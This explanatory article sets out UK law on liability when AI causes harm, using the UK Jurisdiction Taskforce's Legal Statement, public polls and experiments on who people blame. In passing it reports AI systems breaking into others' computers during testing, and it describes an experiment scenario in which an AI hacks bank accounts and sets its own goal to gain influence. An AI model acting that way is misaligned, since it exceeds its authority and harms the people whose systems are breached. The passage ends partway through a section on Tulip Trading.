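# Who is liable when an AI system causes harm: developers' responsibility in UK law and public opinion

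## Who can be held liable in UK law when an AI system causes harm?

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The UK has no general statute that sets out who is liable when an AI system injures a person or loses them money, so anyone who sues has to rely on rules that judges and Parliament made for other purposes. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists data protection, employment, consumer and product liability law among the frameworks that apply. Few cases about AI harm have reached the courts. The fullest account of how the older rules would apply is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms (the Legal Statement), published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by a senior judge.

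People who ask who is "responsible" for an AI accident often mean more than legal liability. A person or company may deserve moral blame without owing compensation, or owe compensation for a lapse that few would call wicked. Regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise AI in their own fields and can fine firms that break the rules, but a fine does not compensate the victim.

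In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant need only show that their case is more likely true than not. Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a company that leaves all its correspondence with investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements sell more of the company's products. Misleading investors knowingly or recklessly is an offence under the Financial Services Act 2012. But because no employee read the messages before they went out, prosecutors might fail to show that the company knew the statements were false or unreasonably took the risk that they were. The investors' claim for compensation could still succeed, because different legal tests would apply.

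### The chain behind a missed tumour

Suppose a hospital in England uses an AI tool to read scans. An application developer, a company that turns a model into a tool for a particular task, built it. The underlying model came from a foundation model developer, a company that trains general-purpose models for others to build products on. The tool marks a patient's scan as clear, the radiologist who checks it agrees, and a tumour goes untreated for months.

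Several more parties are involved in that scan. The taskforce identified them using a framework from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society. Tom Whittaker, a member of the expert group that advised on the Legal Statement, gives the list in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The list has a single entry for users, but it helps to separate the organisation that chose the tool from the person who works with it.

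| Actor | What it does | In the scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Collects or prepares the data that train a model | The firm that assembled and labelled past scans |
| Foundation model developer | Trains a general-purpose model | The company whose model lies underneath the tool |
| Application developer | Turns a model into a tool for one task | The company that sells the scan tool |
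| Hosting supplier | Runs the system on its computers | The cloud company |
| Deployer | Puts the system to use in its own work or offers it to customers | The NHS trust that runs the hospital |
| User | Operates the system | The radiologist |
| Affected third party | Bears the consequences without operating anything | The patient |

One company can fill several of these roles, and the companies may be in different countries. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that none of them sees the whole chain: the developer may know little about how hospitals will use the tool, and the hospital may know little about how its own radiologists will work with it. In a very similar medical example, the Law Commission found that the party closest to the patient can have less influence over the error than a more distant one. The healthcare provider could stop using the tool immediately but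 had little say in its design, so the easiest party to sue may have been badly placed to prevent the mistake. The firm that prepared the data never dealt with the patient, but its choices may have done much to determine which tumours the tool could find.

### Why the claim must name a person or a company

Nobody can sue the scan tool itself, because AI systems do not have legal personality, the status that allows a human being or a company to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The Supreme Court dealt with a related point in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), where the claimant wanted the patent office to name an AI system called DABUS as an inventor. The judges held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person and that an AI system cannot own property.

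Parliament could change this by granting AI systems legal personality, which companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand already have. The Law Commission considered whether some AI systems should have it too. It suggested that there would then always be a defendant, that developers might innovate more freely if liability stopped at the system, and that systems might even behave more safely if they could be liable themselves. However, developers could use their systems as "liability shields", and someone would have to fund a system before it could pay damages. The need for funding seems the most damaging objection from the patient's side, since it would be simpler to make the company pay the patient directly than to make it fund the system. The Commission made no recommendation, and doubted whether any current system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality.

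Because the AI system itself cannot be held liable, some accidents may leave no one liable, which lawyers call a liability gap. The Commission imagined a cleaning robot that injures an infant, for reasons nobody can discover, after its makers had tested it exhaustively and followed every standard. If the makers took all reasonable precautions, they may not have breached any duty, and the family may have no claim in negligence. The Commission added that such gaps are not unique to AI, because the law already leaves many ordinary accidents without compensation. It considered the crucial question to be whether a particular gap is acceptable, given why the law imposes liability.

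### Three routes to compensation

A claimant who has found a person or company to sue has three main ways to proceed.

The first is contract. A party that breaks a promise in a contract must pay for the resulting loss and, depending on the wording, may have to pay even if it took care. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* gives the example of a warranty that a system will reach a stated level of accuracy. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, but an NHS patient normally has no contract with the trust or its suppliers.

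That patient would more likely claim in negligence, which makes defendants liable for foreseeable harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom they owe a duty of care. The taskforce thinks careless users and the makers of narrowly targeted tools are likely to be liable in negligence, but foundation model developers are not in most circumstances.

Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it on producers of defective products, though probably only where the AI forms part of a physical object such as a robot. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if none of the three routes is open, which in the scan example means the patient bears it.

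### Answering for someone else's mistake

Under vicarious liability, an employer must compensate the victims of wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. At first sight, it seems that a hospital that gives an AI tool a job a person used to do should likewise be liable for harm the tool causes.

In English law, a hospital trust cannot be vicariously liable for a scan tool itself. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a liability that someone else has incurred, so there must be a wrongdoer whom the claimant could have sued, and a scan tool cannot be one. The trust is still vicariously liable for the people who work with the tool, for example if a radiologist approved the result without looking at the scan properly.

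Some legal scholars would extend the doctrine further. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, an article in a Canadian law journal, develops a form of vicarious liability to address the concern that harm done by unpredictable, self-modifying systems will be impossible to trace to any human wrong. The taskforce did not adopt such an approach. In the final Legal Statement, it turned to a different rule that it had not discussed in the draft.

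That rule is the non-delegable duty, under which some organisations remain answerable for a duty they owe to particular people even after they hand the work to a contractor. The Supreme Court described its features in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a schoolgirl who suffered brain damage in a swimming lesson that her education authority had contracted out. Such duties are rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, mention schools, prisons and care homes, and the taskforce gives the examples of an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients.

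According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce considers that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step to keep patients safe. This may be the most important point in the Legal Statement for the patient with the missed tumour, who could then sue the trust without having to sue companies in the supply chain. After paying compensation, the trust could bring a claim for contribution, which asks a court to make the tool's developer, if also liable, bear a share.

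The extent of the duty is less certain. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise *Woodland* as making the organisation liable when the contractor has been negligent in doing the work. On that reading, the patient need not prove that the trust was careless but must still prove that the application developer was, so the duty would not help if reasonable care could not have prevented the fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) states the taskforce's conclusion more broadly, saying that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable where AI causes the harm that the organisation had to guard against. No English court has yet had to choose between the two readings in a case about an AI tool. It is also unclear whether a company that merely sells software to a hospital has taken over part of the hospital's work, as the swimming contractor took over part of the school's.

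### Where the Legal Statement comes from and what it is worth

The taskforce exists to promote English law and the UK's courts for technology and digital business. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs it, and the Ministry of Justice supports it. In December 2024 it set up a subcommittee on AI harm. Six barristers under Matthew Lavy KC wrote the text, and 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* names eight other experts they consulted, several of them professors. The public could comment on a draft between 14 January and 13 February 2026, and the final version followed on 7 July.

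It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that the system can generate outputs which nobody determined or programmed in advance. It links this autonomy to three consequences: the output is hard to predict from the input, the reasoning in between is opaque, and the user has limited control over the result. A scan tool that learned from thousands of past images meets the definition, but one that applies a fixed list of rules does not. The definition picks out the features that make people unsure how the ordinary rules apply, but it doesn't create a legal category with its own rules.

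The Legal Statement is narrower in scope than its title suggests, covering only private law and unintended harm. It excludes data protection, intellectual property, competition claims, the economic torts (such as deliberately inducing someone to break a contract), the use of AI to form contracts, and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. The exclusion for public authorities cannot cover every claim against them, since the taskforce's own example of a non-delegable duty involves an NHS trust.

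The Legal Statement does not bind courts, even though a senior judge chairs the taskforce, because it is neither legislation nor a judgment in an actual case. It also does not propose reforms. Judges may still give it weight. Fountain Court Chambers points out that English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets. The taskforce's job is to promote English law, so it had some interest in finding that English law copes well. But it also warned, according to the Law Gazette, that liability gaps may emerge where claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

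### Differences within the UK

The Legal Statement covers only England and Wales. Scotland has its own courts and private law, in which negligence is part of the law of delict rather than tort. The two are similar, and the modern law of negligence in both jurisdictions goes back to a Scottish case, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), so a Scottish judge might well find the taskforce's reasoning on negligence useful. The Consumer Protection Act's rules on defective products apply in Scotland as well as in England and Wales.

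Northern Ireland also has its own courts. Its negligence law is close to England's, but its law on defective products is about to diverge from the rest of the UK's. A 1987 order currently makes producers strictly liable there. Under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit arrangement that keeps Northern Ireland in line with many EU rules on goods, a new EU directive is due to replace the current rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to CMS's *Product Liability Reform in the UK*, Westminster must write the directive into Northern Ireland law through secondary legislation. The directive counts software as a product. If the scan tool went on sale after that date, a patient in Belfast might be able to claim against its maker without proving carelessness, while a patient in Manchester or Glasgow with the same missed tumour probably could not.

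## Whom does the British public hold responsible?

When an AI system breaks into someone else's computers, most people in Britain blame the company behind it. In 2026 several systems did this while their developers were testing them. Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) said this raised an untested legal question. The polling company YouGov then asked the British public who bears the most responsibility for incidents of this kind. 56% chose "the company that built and deployed the AI system", 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered. Another 14% did not know.

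Age made little difference to the main answer, which 55% to 58% of each age group chose. People over 65 were more likely to blame individual researchers or engineers (21%, compared with 10% to 14% in the younger groups).

Some people who blamed individuals may have wanted them disciplined or prosecuted. If they were thinking about compensation, though, the same company would usually have to pay it through vicarious liability. On that reading, up to 70% of the public named someone whose mistakes the AI company would have to pay for.

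The main answer combines building an AI system with deploying it. That was reasonable for these incidents, because the same company built and ran the system. But the 56% is hard to apply to a case like the missed tumour, where one company builds the scan tool and an NHS trust uses it. People who blame the builder and people who blame the organisation using the system would both have picked this answer.

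YouGov also asked who was *most* responsible, so respondents could choose only one party. But courts can find several parties liable for the same harm and divide the cost between them. More people than the 7% who chose the breached company probably think it should bear part of the loss if its security was poor.

### Support for legal liability

YouGov went on to ask what rules should be in place to prevent such incidents.

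| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Legal liability for companies whose AI systems cause damage | 64% |
| Stricter government regulation of AI testing | 61% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 42% |
| Industry self-regulation and voluntary codes | 24% |

The figures add up to far more than 100%, so people could evidently choose several measures. Those who did not choose liability may not have objected to it. The question also presented liability as a way to prevent incidents, and people might answer differently if a pollster described a victim and asked who should pay.

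More importantly for the law, the question does not separate liability for carelessness from strict liability. Someone who thinks a company should pay only if it tested its system badly could choose the first measure, and so could someone who thinks it should pay however well it tested. Those two people would disagree about the Law Commission's exhaustively tested cleaning robot, and the 64% does not show how many people would want its makers to pay. The figure also does not settle what people are "entitled to expect" of a product, which is the legal test for a defect and is for a judge to apply.

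General dislike of AI companies may also have raised the 56% and the 64%. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. A poll could check this by describing the same break-in as the work of ordinary software from a company people like.

### Wrong answers from a company's chatbot

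An earlier YouGov survey did distinguish the developer from the business using the system. In March 2024, YouGov asked roughly 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most responsible for ensuring that a company's chatbot gives accurate information. Research Live's *Brands deemed 'most to blame' for chatbot errors, study suggests* reports that 54% chose the company using the chatbot and 26% chose its developer. Only 3% chose the customer, and another 3% said nobody was to blame.

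Those percentages are averages across all 17 markets, and British respondents may have divided differently. On the simpler question of whether companies should generally be responsible for incorrect information that a chatbot gives on their behalf, 81% of UK respondents said they should, the highest share in any of the markets. For incorrect information on a company's website, the figure was 88%, so a small minority seem to excuse a business for a chatbot's mistake but not for one on an ordinary web page.

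The results depended heavily on which question was asked. Across all the markets, 71% agreed that companies should be responsible for their chatbots' errors, but only 54% put the company first when the developer was also an option. Some people evidently hold the business responsible but the developer more so. A poll that mentions only one company will therefore tend to overstate how firmly the public has settled on that company as the responsible party.

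The AI company comes first in one survey, while the developer is a distant second in the other. One explanation for the difference is that people blame whoever seems to be in control. The AI companies designed and ran the tests that went wrong, whereas a shop or an airline decides to offer its customers a chatbot and can withdraw it.

This fits both results, but so do other explanations. A customer knows which airline gave the wrong answer but may not know who built its chatbot. The chatbot question was about a duty to get things right, whereas the 2026 question was about blame after something had gone wrong. A break-in is also more alarming than a wrong answer about a refund, and more than two years passed between the surveys. In the 2026 poll, no separate business was using the system, so people could not have blamed one instead of the developer.

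### Do people blame whoever is in control?

Experiments can test the explanation better because researchers can change one part of a story and keep most of the rest the same. For *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited British and American adults online and told them about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

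One of the experiments, with about 160 participants, had three versions. In the first, the user told the system to make money by hacking the bank. In the second, he asked it only to make money quickly, and the system chose the method. In the third, the system also chose the goal, after working out that money would bring it influence. A later experiment, with 159 participants, repeated the first two versions and added a careless developer. In the first, the developer's own tests had shown that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the second, the developer had not tested the system properly.

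| Version of the story | Blame for user | Blame for AI system | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses the method | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
| AI chooses both goal and method | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

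The first two rows support the control explanation. When the system chose the method, blame for the user fell by 37 points and blame for the system rose by 27. These changes were 1.36 and 0.86 standard deviations respectively, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

However, the user's intentions changed along with his control. Participants could have blamed the man who ordered a bank robbery more for his motive alone, since he wanted a crime to happen and the man who asked for money quickly may not have. The control explanation also fits the third row poorly, because the user has even less influence over events there but receives almost exactly the same blame as in the second.

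In another of the experiments, the AI system gave the order and a human did the hacking. The human received a blame score of 87 for carrying out the AI's order, compared with 47 for the AI when it carried out a human's. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse. If so, perceived control affects blame, though people may simply be more willing to blame a human than a machine.

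The developer's scores are the most relevant to liability. The developer was only distantly connected to the theft and gave no instructions, but participants blamed it heavily whether or not the user had ordered the crime. The difference between its two scores, 78 and 82, was small enough that it could be chance (0.15 standard deviations). Participants thought a developer that had seen the test results was better able to foresee the harm than one that had tested too little, but they did not blame it more. They seem to have judged inadequate testing about as harshly as ignoring a known danger.

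Adding the developer also appears to have lowered the user's score. Where he had made only the vague request, he scored 50 without a developer in the story and 36 with one. The version with the developer also had him go grocery shopping and leave the system unsupervised, which should have counted against him. This comparison is between separate groups of participants and only just reaches statistical significance, so it is weaker evidence than the other results.

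A further experiment described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user's request was vague, this description reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28. Participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame, but they still blamed the user less when the story included more possible culprits. A poll's list of possible culprits could have a similar effect.

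The experiment has two gaps that matter for UK law. Both developers in it were careless, so the scores cannot show whether people would also blame one that had tested its system thoroughly. The user was a private individual dealing directly with a general-purpose system, with no hospital, bank or airline between him and the developer. The participants were English speakers who take paid online surveys, and the results combine British and American answers.

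Other researchers have had trouble isolating the effect of autonomy. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes three studies of how people blame AI systems, their developers and their users. In the third, the researchers tried to vary how autonomous a system seemed, but participants' perceptions did not change as intended. In the reasons participants gave, the most important factor was whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all.

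People probably assign responsibility partly according to control, provided control includes the power to prevent harm beforehand. The developer in the bank story could have tested more thoroughly or delayed the release, just as the airline could have checked its chatbot before customers used it. The evidence so far suggests that people do not blame only whoever acted last.

### When people blame the AI system itself

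The answers reported from YouGov's 2026 poll do not include the AI system. Some people would have blamed it, and an American experiment suggests that, without that option, many of them would not choose the company.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people to act as jurors in two accidents each, from a set of four that included a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI at least some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

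Three participants initially gave the same answer in the manuscript case: 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, one of them moved its whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their original shares, which left the victim with 12%, the company with 47% and the user with 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the company's to 30%.

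If the company should take over all of the AI's share, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) gave the company too little. But many of those answers only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, as the second participant's did. The victim or the user received more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The 27% figure is the fairer measure of blame that moved away from the company, because someone who scales up every share has not changed their mind about how the human parties compare.

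This would rarely affect a verdict in an English court, because judges decide almost all negligence claims without a jury, but it does affect how to read a poll. Some of the people who blamed the engineers or the breached company in 2026 might have chosen the AI system if they could. Nguyen and colleagues also treated the deployer and the developer as one party, leaving the two companies to settle the matter between themselves by contract, so their results separate the two no better than YouGov's do.

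Participants in the experiment seem to have decided who was at fault without much regard to what each party would have to pay. In the last stage, an on-screen calculator showed them these amounts. Some participants were working under American rules that make the payment jump at a certain percentage of fault, for example by giving nothing to a victim who is even slightly to blame. Only 10 of 258 answers under those rules crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group.

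Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research by Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. If the British public thinks the same way, polls about blame may understate how much it wants developers to pay. No British poll has yet included both questions.

### Testing and regulation

British views on what companies should have to do before an accident are better documented. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a nationally representative poll of 1,928 UK adults, commissioned by the Ada Lovelace Institute in late 2025. It found that 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of AI that causes harm. The same share agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are "proved to be safe, even if this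 slows things down".

That last statement is easy to agree with, since few people will say they want unsafe products, and it leaves out the possible downsides of delay, such as a longer wait for a tool that detects cancer. Parker was also arguing for stricter rules. But respondents did not agree with every statement. Only 38% accepted that keeping up with other countries was important "even if this means lighter rules".

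An earlier survey for the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which does research on data science and AI, had similar results using a different question. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* says the survey took place in November 2024 and used a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random. YouGov, by contrast, surveys people who have signed up to take part. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) draws attention to groups that surveys often miss, including people with low incomes or few digital skills.

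Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *BSA 42*, part of the British Social Attitudes series. They found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations prohibited some uses and guided the rest, up from 62% in 2023. Political views made only a small difference, with 76% of the most left-wing third and 70% of the most right-wing third choosing this answer. Income and digital skills appeared to matter more.

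Respondents could choose any number of eight measures, including regular checks for discrimination and a procedure for appealing to a human specialist, but compensation was not among them. People who want more regulation may also want developers to pay for accidents, and YouGov's similar figures for the two in 2026 make that plausible. But someone could equally favour strict testing because it might make lawsuits unnecessary.

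Distrust may help explain why so few people in YouGov's poll supported self-regulation. In the late-2025 poll, 51% said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Parker reports that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. That may be why 89% thought it important for AI regulation to be independent.

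## Can an injured person sue the developer for negligence?

Most of the public wants safety testing, and a developer that tests badly may have to compensate the people its system injures. They can succeed in negligence only if the developer owed them a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or class of people. The patient with the missed tumour could try to sue the NHS trust, the application developer or the foundation model developer.

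To win a claim against any of them, the patient would have to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than the law required, and caused foreseeable harm. Causation may be hard to prove in all three claims when nobody can reconstruct why the tool marked the scan as clear. On the Legal Statement's reasoning, the other requirements would probably apply as follows.

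| Defendant | Duty to the patient? | Possible breach | Foreseeable harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS trust, including its radiologist | Yes | Buying the tool without checking it, or approving the result without looking properly | Yes |
| Application developer | Probably, if radiologists would struggle to spot the tool's errors | Testing on too few kinds of tumour, or not telling hospitals about a known weakness | Yes, because the tool exists to find tumours |
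| Foundation model developer | Probably not | Releasing the model with a known fault in reading images | Only if it should have expected this use |

### How courts recognise a new duty

The trust's duty is the easiest to establish because the courts settled long ago that doctors owe a duty to their patients. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a radiologist owes the same duty whether or not they use AI to read a scan.

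No precedent settles whether an AI developer owes a patient a duty of care. For years, many lawyers and judges answered such new questions with a three-part test they took from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). The harm had to be foreseeable, the parties' relationship had to be close enough (known as proximity), and it had to be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty.

In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court rejected the idea that *Caparo* had laid down a three-part test for every case. Police officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer in Huddersfield had knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail 76-year-old passer-by. The Court of Appeal had applied the test and found that the officers owed her no duty. Lord Reed, giving the main judgment, said that courts should follow precedent where it exists, and that established principles already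 covered the careless injury of a passer-by. He said judges should reason by analogy with earlier decisions, and consider whether a duty would be just and reasonable, only in new kinds of case. Goudkamp and Nolan (2023), in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, call this a striking rejection of the long search for a general formula.

The best analogy for the scan tool is probably *Donoghue v Stevenson*. May Donoghue said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle containing a decomposed snail. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone, but the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to the consumer. The opaque bottle mattered because nobody could have inspected the contents between the factory and the glass.

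The taskforce applies a similar condition to the application developer, which may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its tool was likely to make errors that radiologists would find hard to detect and that would cause harm. If any competent radiologist would have noticed the tumour, the developer could argue that it was entitled to rely on the hospital's check. The check can therefore weaken the patient's claim against the developer, though the patient would then have a strong claim against the trust.

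The taskforce also drew on *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), a Canadian case about a ruptured breast implant (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). The manufacturer had not adequately warned surgeons of the risk. The decision does not bind English judges, but it shows how a supplier can owe a duty to a patient it deals with only through a doctor.

### Why financial loss is harder to recover

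The patient has suffered a physical injury, which makes a duty of care easier to establish. Any earnings lost during treatment would form part of the same claim. Pure economic loss is different because it does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. Suppose the scan tool stopped working and a private clinic had to turn patients away for a week. The lost fees would be pure economic loss, and the clinic would normally have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover them.

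Courts are cautious here because a single mistake can cause financial losses for a huge number of people. In *Caparo*, a company claimed it had lost money on shares because the auditors had approved inaccurate accounts. The auditors owed a duty to the shareholders as a body, but not to everyone who might read the accounts and decide to invest.

There is an exception where the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant within a special relationship, as an adviser may when they know a client will rely on their advice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the taskforce's draft takes this approach to economic loss. A foundation model developer will rarely have such a relationship with someone who loses money through another company's app. Separate rules, known as negligent misstatement, apply to careless false statements.

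### Why the foundation model developer is harder to sue

The taskforce thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* links the phrase about insufficient testing to checks further down the supply chain, so the taskforce evidently had in mind a company that puts someone else's model to a use it has not tested properly, rather than a developer that tests too little.

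The main reason for this conclusion is that people can use a general-purpose model for so many tasks that it is hard to show its developer should have foreseen a particular one. In the scan example, the application developer also chose the model, adapted it to medical images and decided that it was good enough to sell. It was therefore much better placed than the model's developer to discover that the finished tool missed certain tumours.

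The first reason becomes less convincing as foundation models become more widely used. A company that trains a general-purpose model can easily foresee that somebody will use it in medicine, but it may find it harder to foresee that the model will miss small tumours in a particular kind of scan. A court would have to decide how specific the foresight must be, and its answer could settle the case.

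The taskforce did not rule out a duty of care altogether. On Mandagere's reading, a foundation model developer may owe one where a foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm. Mandagere points to *Raine v OpenAI*, a California case in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a young man's suicide, partly by discouraging him from confiding in his parents. OpenAI says the chatbot advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources.

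An English court would not have to follow the result, but the taskforce's distinction does not help a developer on facts like these. OpenAI trained the model and also offered the chatbot to the public, so there was no separate application developer to test it. Talking with a distressed person is also a much more obvious use of a chatbot than reading scans is of a general-purpose model.

### Does publishing a risk assessment increase the danger of being sued?

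Some developers publish assessments of what their models might do wrong. Suppose the foundation model developer had reported before release that its model sometimes overlooked small abnormalities in medical images. The patient's lawyers would use that report to argue that the missed tumour was foreseeable.

In *Robinson*, one of the officers accepted that the police had identified a significant risk that the suspect would run, and that he knew an escape could endanger the public. The trial judge took this evidence into account when he found that injury to Mrs Robinson was foreseeable. A developer's own report could similarly help show that harm was foreseeable, although English courts do not appear to have decided the point for AI.

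A developer would not necessarily be safer if it kept quiet, because the law also considers what a reasonable developer should have foreseen. A company that never looked for the weakness could still lose. But foreseeable harm alone does not create a duty of care. In *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire*, the courts held that police investigating a series of murders owed no duty to the killer's potential victims, however foreseeable another murder was.

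A good report could even help the model's developer by showing that it took reasonable care. If the report gave the model's error rate on scans, the application developer could test for the problem, choose another model or warn hospitals. A vague statement that AI can make mistakes would not help much. The model's developer would be in the weakest legal position if it had measured the error rate but not disclosed it.

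Publishing a risk probably makes it easier to prove that the harm was foreseeable, but it may also make it harder to prove that the developer was careless. A developer that publishes a serious risk and then does nothing about it makes foreseeability easier to prove without making carelessness any harder to prove.

### When someone else misuses the system

Nobody intended to harm the patient. Suppose instead that a criminal used a general-purpose model to write software that shut down the hospital's computers, and patients suffered as a result. The criminal would be liable but might be impossible to find, so the patients might try to sue the model's developer.

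English law does not generally make one person liable for harm that another person causes. *Court of Appeal refuses to strike out novel foreign ship breaking yard* (Heppinstall, 2021) describes the exceptions as a developing area of law. One exception applies to a defendant that created the "source of danger". In *Robinson*, the Supreme Court gave the example of prison officers who left young offenders unsupervised on an island, where it was foreseeable that they would damage property while trying to escape. Its other example was a police force that entrusted a gun to a probationary officer who had shown signs of mental instability.

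The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" for a developer to be liable in this way for releasing a model without suitable safeguards, if it knew that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. It expects such cases to be rare. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two situations in which liability is more likely: the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the defendant had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The facts would have to be more extreme for a more general-purpose system.

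The taskforce explained its caution by comparing the developer to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some people will use its knives to commit violent crimes, but it is not generally liable to the victims. Freshfields explains that the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation.

A&O Shearman objects that the misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences than the misuse of a knife. A criminal might use a model to attack thousands of organisations, for example. Reasonable people take more precautions when more is at stake, so this is a good reason to expect more precautions from a developer that owes a duty of care. It is a weaker reason for finding a duty in the first place, because English courts are reluctant to impose a duty towards an indefinite class of people, and the more people a model could harm, the larger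 that class becomes.

Another difference is that a knife manufacturer loses control of a knife when it sells it, while a developer that runs its model on its own computers can often monitor how customers use it and cut them off. That brings the developer closer to the taskforce's second situation. If it received clear warnings that a customer was attacking hospitals and left the account open, the comparison with a knife manufacturer would no longer fit. The comparison would fit better if the developer had released the model for anyone to download, because it could not then take the model back. This could give developers an unfortunate incentive to give up control, although releasing a dangerous model without safeguards might itself create a source of danger.

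### A shipbroker and a dangerous shipyard

The most useful case for someone suing over misuse is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Hamida Begum (on behalf of MD Khalil Mollah) v Maran (UK) Ltd* (2021) (*Begum v Maran*). Mohammed Khalil Mollah fell to his death in 2018 while breaking up an oil tanker on a beach in Bangladesh, where workers dismantled ships by hand without harnesses or scaffolding. His widow sued Maran, an English shipbroker that had arranged the tanker's sale to an intermediary for more than $16 million. She argued that Maran must have known where the ship was going because the price was high and little fuel was left on board. For the purposes of the appeal, the court assumed that Maran knew.

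Norton Rose Fulbright (2021) sets out the two arguments for a duty of care. The first was that the tanker was a dangerous product, like the ginger beer in *Donoghue*. The judges were doubtful, because the snail was in the bottle from the start, whereas the danger to Mr Mollah seemed to come from the way the shipyard did the work. The second was that Maran had created the source of danger by sending the ship to the shipyard. The court considered this an unusual extension of the law, but thought both arguments strong enough to go to trial.

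The court decided only that the claim was not bound to fail, not that Maran owed a duty. The widow also faced a possible one-year time limit under Bangladeshi law. The facts were unusually favourable to her because Maran dealt with one ship, and almost every tanker of that size went to yards with terrible safety records. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has many users, most of whom commit no crime with it.

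The judges' remarks about the sale contract may be more relevant to developers. The contract required the buyer to choose a yard with good safety practices, but the evidence suggested that everyone involved knew the buyer would ignore this. Lord Justice Coulson suggested that Maran could have tried to make payment depend on delivery to a safer yard. By the same reasoning, a developer would gain little from banning hacking in its terms of use if it knew that customers ignored the ban and it did not try to enforce it.

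### Could safety updates create a duty?

The taskforce also suggests that an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has sent out software updates to deal with risks of harm. It relies on the Court of Appeal's 2023 decision in *Tulip Trading v Van der Laan*. In that case, a company associated with Craig Wright, who claims to have invented bitcoin, said it had lost access to about $4 billion of bitcoin in a hack. The company sued the developers who maintained the software, arguing that they should write a patch to give it back control of the bitcoin.

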